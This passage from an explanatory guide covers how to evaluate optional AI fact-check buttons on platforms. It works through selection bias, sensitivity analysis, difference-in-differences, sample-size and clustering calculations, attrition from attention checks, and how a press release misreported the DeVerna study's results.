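A survey taken before the platform launched the button could provide the 35% figure, if belief would have stayed the same without the button. The evaluator could then use it in place of the figure from the group without the button in an offer design, and calculate the effect on choosers (−10 points).

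### How strong would an unmeasured cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts from an estimate and asks how much an unrecorded difference between choosers and decliners could change it. Suppose the platform in the example doesn't know who follows the politician. Following her goes with a 50-point increase in belief, from 10% to 60%. If nothing else distinguishes choosers from decliners, then

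selection bias = 50 points × (share of choosers who follow her − share of decliners who do)

Subtracting this bias from the opt-in difference of +15 gives the effect on choosers:

| How much more common followers are among choosers | Selection bias | Effect on choosers |
|---|---|---|
| No more common | 0 | +15 points |
| 10 percentage points | +5 points | +10 points |
| 30 percentage points | +15 points | 0 |
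| 50 percentage points (the example) | +25 points | −10 points |

The apparent harm disappears if followers are 30 percentage points more common among users who opt in than among those who opt out. A trait that raised belief by 20 points would have to be 75 percentage points more common to explain the whole result, and one that raised it by less than 15 points could not do so alone. The evaluator then has to judge whether a strong enough trait is likely to exist.

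Analysts often judge a hypothetical unrecorded trait by comparing it with the traits they have recorded. Gordon and colleagues knew the experimental results for the 15 Facebook campaigns, so they could calculate how informative an unrecorded trait would have to be to remove the remaining error. In Study 4, it would have to be about as informative as the census data, which contributed little. In Study 9, it would need five to ten times the explanatory power of everything they had recorded.

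Passing such a test doesn't mean that an estimate is accurate, as the Windows study shows. Young and Dillon calculated how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to reduce each estimated effect to zero. For general performance, it would have to explain 1.3% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the choice to turn on the feature. For the targeted outcome, it would have to explain 74.8%. The targeted-outcome estimate, which was clearly wrong, therefore looked much more robust than the general-performance estimate, which agreed with the experiment.

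This happened because the test checks whether the true effect could be zero. The feature's estimated effect on the targeted outcome was too large for any plausible unmeasured cause to explain all of it, but such a cause could still exaggerate it. An evaluator deciding whether a warning is worthwhile should ask how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be before the true effect could be too small to justify the warning, not just before it could be zero.

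### Launches, defaults and outages

Platforms sometimes change who can see a warning for reasons unrelated to users' beliefs. These *natural experiments* can replace random assignment, but using one requires an assumption about why the change happened when and where it did.

In a *staggered launch*, some regions get the button before others. Suppose belief in a false claim is 35% in two regions, and news coverage then makes it more believable everywhere. Belief falls to 33% in the region that gets the button and rises to 37% in the region that is still waiting. Subtracting one change from the other gives the offer effect:

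(33 − 35) − (37 − 35) = −4 points

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that belief would have changed by the same amount in both regions if neither had received the button, though the regions can start at different levels. The assumption would fail if the platform launched first in the region where the false claim was spreading fastest. The evaluator can check whether belief changed by similar amounts in both regions in earlier months. If it did, that makes the assumption more credible but doesn't prove it.

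*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) applies this method to the human-written notes on X. The researchers separately analyzed two changes in who could see the notes, because the program was still developing between them. AI warnings may change even faster. If the company replaces the model halfway through a launch, early and late regions receive different warnings.

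A changed default can substitute for a randomized one. Suppose a platform starts showing warnings automatically to every account created after May 1. The evaluator can compare people who joined in the last days of April with those who joined in the first days of May. This assumes the two groups are alike and nothing else changed on that date. A publicity campaign about the warnings would break the assumption by attracting a different kind of user, and so would a redesign of the feed on the same day.

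During an *outage*, people click on the button but the warning doesn't load. The evaluator can compare them with people who clicked shortly before or after. If the timing of the failure is unrelated to the claims and users on the platform at that moment, the difference between the two groups is the warning's effect on people who choose to see it, as it is when a platform randomizes after the click. A routine fault in a data center might meet this condition. A crash caused by millions of people checking a breaking story would not, since both the story and the people checking it are unusual. The comparison may also be distorted if the error message itself affects belief or if some users find the answer elsewhere.

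### What a log of choices can show

A platform can describe how people use a warning without making any of these assumptions. With a complete log, it can see how many users open the warning, who they are, when they open it and on which posts. The finding that people who request fact checks from Grok lean Republican is valid without an experiment, because it isn't about how the fact checks affect them.

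Data on who opens the warnings and when people request them can reveal problems that an average effect would hide. If the people who most often share false claims almost never open the warnings, the warnings aren't reaching them. If requests surge in the first hour after a news event and the AI takes two hours to find reliable sources, many users will get a poor answer. The platform can also ask fact-checkers to grade a random sample of the warnings that people opened, to estimate how often users receive a wrong verdict.

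The platform can also record how many people believe a claim after opening the warning, if it asks them. In the example, 16 of the 40 people who chose the warning still believed the claim, which is a good reason to find out whether they understood the warning.

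## Planning, checking and reporting an evaluation

Suppose a news app plans to add a "Check this claim" button that opens an AI-written fact check. The company is willing to run an experiment first to find out whether the button would reduce belief in false stories. Before any user sees the button, the company has to make most of the choices that prevent selection bias.

### From the decision to the analysis plan

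The company first writes down the decision it faces, whether to launch a button, and the effect that decision depends on, which is the offer effect. It also sets the smallest effect that would justify the cost, say a drop of 2.5 percentage points in belief in false stories. Without that figure, it can't work out how many users the evaluation needs, and it could call almost any drop a success afterwards.

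Two groups are enough, one with the button and one without. A third group that sees every fact check automatically is useful only if the company might show the checks by default. The app randomizes accounts, not stories, because a user who sees the button on some stories may judge stories without it differently. If the fact check were a public reply that everyone in a thread could read, the app would have to randomize whole threads.

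The company needs to measure belief in true stories as well as false ones. Suppose the button lowers belief in false stories from 50% to 45% and belief in true stories from 70% to 65%. Discernment, the difference between the two, is still 20 points, so users have become more suspicious of all the stories but no better at telling true from false. Results for false stories alone would make the button look successful. Human fact-checkers should rate the stories before the experiment begins. If the AI decided which stories were false, lower belief in a true story it had mislabeled would count as a success. The company should put the question about belief to a random sample of users in both groups, whether or not they clicked.

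For each account, the app logs the assigned group, every appearance of the button, every click, whether the text loaded, the verdict and the AI model version. In the group without the button, it logs when the button would have appeared, so that analysts can compare the same stories in both groups. Analysts can use these records to distinguish users who declined a check from users who never reached the story or who clicked and got an error.

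Finally, the company puts a dated analysis plan in a public registry, specifying that the main result will be the difference in belief between all accounts in the button group and all accounts in the other group. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for medical trials that is a good template. Researchers who follow it report, among other things, any analyses they added later, whom they included in each analysis and in which group, and how they handled missing data. The statement also provides a diagram for tracking participants through the trial.

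The analyst can test the plan on simulated data. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials of social programs, recommends such simulations for complicated designs. The analyst could simulate the 100-user example many times, with an effect on choosers of −10 points and selection bias of +25. If the analysis code gives an effect on choosers of about +15, the sum of the two, it is comparing users who opted in with users who opted out.

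### How many people the experiment needs

Two conventions determine the size of most experiments. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of finding an effect when there is none. *Power*, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

Suppose about half of users believe a false story, and n users in each group answer one question about it. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then √(0.5/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But estimates vary, and one in five falls short of the true effect by more than 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

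effect = 2.8 × √(0.5/n)

n = 3.92/effect² ≈ 4/effect²

If everyone in one group sees the fact check and it changes belief by 5 points, the experiment needs 4/0.05² = 1,600 people per group. With a button, the groups differ only by the offer effect, which is take-up times the effect of seeing the check:

n ≈ 4/(take-up × effect)²

| Take-up | Offer effect if seeing the check changes belief by 5 points | People needed per group |
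|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 6,400 |
| 25% | 1.25 points | 25,600 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 160,000 |

Halving take-up quadruples the number of people an experiment needs. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* gives the same inverse-square rule and applies it to the difference in take-up between the groups. If 50% of people with the button see the check and 10% of people without the button see the check elsewhere, the difference is 40 percentage points and the experiment needs 10,000 people per group.

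The inverse-square rule assumes that the effect on people who opt in stays the same as take-up falls. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* shows that the rule is too pessimistic when the people who benefit most are the most likely to take part. In one calculation, power falls from 99.7% at full take-up to 64.7% at half take-up if benefits and participation are unrelated, but only to 90.4% if people join strictly in order of benefit. At 5% take-up, power is very low in both cases. The rule is still the safer basis for planning, because the people who open a fact check may be the ones it affects least.

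The news app's company wants to detect an offer effect of 2.5 points, so it needs 6,400 people per group regardless of how many users click the button. If it expects only 10% to click, the check would have to change those users' belief by 25 points to produce that effect, and the company might reconsider the button before paying for an experiment.

An evaluator who wants to know only whether the check works for people who click can randomize after the click. This requires 3,200 clickers, which at 10% take-up means giving 32,000 users the button. Randomizing the offer would require 320,000 users.

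DeVerna and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 44 participants per group and aimed for 250 for more precision. Even so, the estimated effect of offering the warnings on belief in false headlines had a standard error of 3.0 points. The true effect would have had to be about 8.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Because 54% of people offered the warnings opted in, that corresponds to an effect of about 16 points among those who opted in.

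### Why 40 answers from one person are not 40 people

The figure of 1,600 assumes one answer per person. If 80 people per group each judged 20 false stories, they would also supply 1,600 answers, but that would be far too few people. Someone who believes almost everything will probably believe the twentieth story too, so that answer adds little information.

The *intracluster correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between people. If each person gives m answers, the analyst multiplies the number of answers needed by

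1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 20 stories per person and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the experiment needs 1,600 × 4.8 = 7,680 answers per group, or 384 people. Adding more stories has a limited effect on the number of people needed. With 100 stories each, the experiment would still need 333 people per group, and no number of stories would bring that below 320.

The analysis also has to allow for the similarity between each person's answers, usually with *clustered* standard errors. Without clustering, displaying the checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment seems to raise belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT correctly identified (p = 0.014 after a correction for multiple tests). Clustering triples the standard error, which is equivalent to discarding eight ninths of the answers, and the effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.34).

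### How selection comes back after random assignment

Dropping people after assignment can make the groups different again, because the warning may influence who gets dropped. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, examined experimental articles from three leading political science journals. In 46.7% of them, researchers had selected participants or adjusted results using something they measured after the treatment began. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

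*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) describes a survey about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons lab. Participants read that a nuclear strike would be 90% effective and a conventional strike 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on their group. The original researchers dropped anyone who then misstated how the two compared. Aronow and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,733 people and kept everyone. Some participants had failed the check because they saw the gap between 90% and 70% as large, when the "correct" answer was moderate. With them included, support for a nuclear strike was almost the same in the 70% and 45% groups. Dropping them had hidden how strongly people reacted to the smaller gap.

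DeVerna and colleagues used an attention check. Before the headlines, they told participants that one would claim the sky is yellow and that they should answer "Yes" to it. That headline then appeared at a random point among the other 40. In the seven groups with data, between 50% and 67% of participants failed, and the researchers excluded them. The counts below follow from the published percentages and final group sizes:

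| Group | Assigned | Failed the attention check | Dropped out | Analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, control | 683 | 432 (63%) | 10 (1%) | 241 (35%) |
| Belief, optional | 645 | 350 (54%) | 34 (5%) | 261 (40%) |
| Sharing, control | 557 | 280 (50%) | 10 (2%) | 267 (48%) |
| Sharing, optional | 635 | 349 (55%) | 23 (4%) | 263 (41%) |

A participant could read every headline carefully and still fail the attention check by forgetting the instruction and denying that the sky is yellow, while anyone who answered "Yes" to everything passed. The study may therefore have kept too many people who habitually say yes, and they would widen the gap in sharing between headlines whose checks were opened and those whose checks were not.

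### What the attrition tests can rule out

DeVerna and colleagues tested whether each fact-check group lost a different share of its participants than its control group did. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant difference only between the sharing control group and the sharing group that saw human-written checks. They could not test the sharing group that was forced to see ChatGPT's checks because a data-collection error had left its failure rate unknown.

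A test of total losses can miss differences that partly cancel. In the belief groups, the control group lost 65% of its participants and the optional group lost 60%, a gap that chance could explain. But the control group failed the attention check more often and dropped out less often, and chance alone would produce gaps as large as either of these in no more than about one experiment in 1,000.

Even identical losses would not prove that the remaining groups are alike. Imagine two groups of 100 people and a fact check that has no effect:

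- In each group, 60 people always pass the attention check, and 30% of them believe the claim.
- Another 20 pass only when there are no fact checks to tire them, and 70% of them believe it.
- The last 20 pass only when fact checks keep them interested, and 30% of them believe it.

Each group loses 20 people, leaving 80 in each. In the control group, 32 of the 80 (40%) believe the claim, compared with 24 of the 80 (30%) in the fact-check group, so a fact-check that has no effect appears to lower belief by 10 percentage points.

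Aronow and colleagues also warn that similar ages or education levels among the remaining participants don't prove that the groups are comparable. This similarity is especially weak evidence here because the survey company recruited participants to fill quotas for such characteristics.

Worst-case bounds don't help either, because only 35% of the belief control group and 40% of the optional group were included in the analysis. These shares add up to less than 100%, so there may be nobody who would have been included whichever group they were assigned to. The data therefore put no limits on the effect among such people.

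ChatGPT's checks could have caused the whole 24-point gap in belief between opened and unopened false headlines only if the exclusions hid an offer effect of about 13 points. A hidden effect of 3 or 4 points is much more plausible. The evidence that the opt-in comparison is badly biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that offering the checks had no effect.

The groups that saw human-written checks also have a problem, because their control groups date from a year earlier. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that changes in the survey company's recruitment may explain the difference in losses. Recruiting a new control group at the same time would have restored the random comparison.

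The simplest way to avoid biased exclusions is to put attention checks before random assignment. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects Americans' views of China, planned to do this. One check is a question about movie tastes with instructions to select "Romance" and "Science Fiction" regardless of one's preferences. The researchers also said in advance that they would test for unequal dropout and, if they found it, report reweighted results and bounds. Early checks may change how people answer later questions, as *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) points out, but they can't make the groups different because everyone takes them before assignment.

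### Questions for judging a published claim

A reader can test most claims about optional warnings with a few questions:

- Which two groups does the claim compare, and did chance decide who was in each?
- Does the result include everyone in the assigned groups, even people who never opened the warning?
- How many people did the researchers exclude after assignment, and from which groups?
- What share of people opened the warning?
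- Did the researchers measure the outcome for true items as well as false ones?
- Does the margin of error allow for several answers from the same person?
- Did the researchers plan this comparison before they saw the data?

The first question catches the most common mistake, which is often a matter of a few words. DeVerna and colleagues' results for sharing false headlines support three different sentences:

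| Comparison | Result | What a writer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Optional group minus control group | −0.8 points | "Offering the checks did not detectably change sharing." |
| The same difference divided by take-up | −1.3 points | "Seeing the checks did not detectably change sharing among people who chose to open them, assuming the offer alone had no effect." |
| Opened minus unopened checks, within the optional group | +30.5 points | "People were more willing to share headlines whose checks they had opened, but this does not show that the checks were the reason." |

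Indiana University's press release on the experiment said that people given the option to see AI fact checks were more likely to share news. That description covers the whole optional group, including everyone who turned the checks down, so a reader would naturally assume that this group shared more than the control group. In fact, its willingness to share was slightly lower for false headlines and about 1.5 points lower for true ones, differences that chance could easily explain.

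The increase reported in the press release comes from comparing opened checks with unopened ones. The paper's abstract describes participants who had the option "and choose to do so", but the press release leaves out that qualification. The comparison of opened and unopened checks was also exploratory, whereas the researchers had preregistered the comparison with the control group.

A correct version would be: "Giving people the option to see ChatGPT's fact checks did not detectably change their willingness to share true or false headlines." If the press release also mentioned the larger difference, it could add: "People who had this option were more willing to share the headlines they chose to check, but the study cannot show whether the fact checks caused this."
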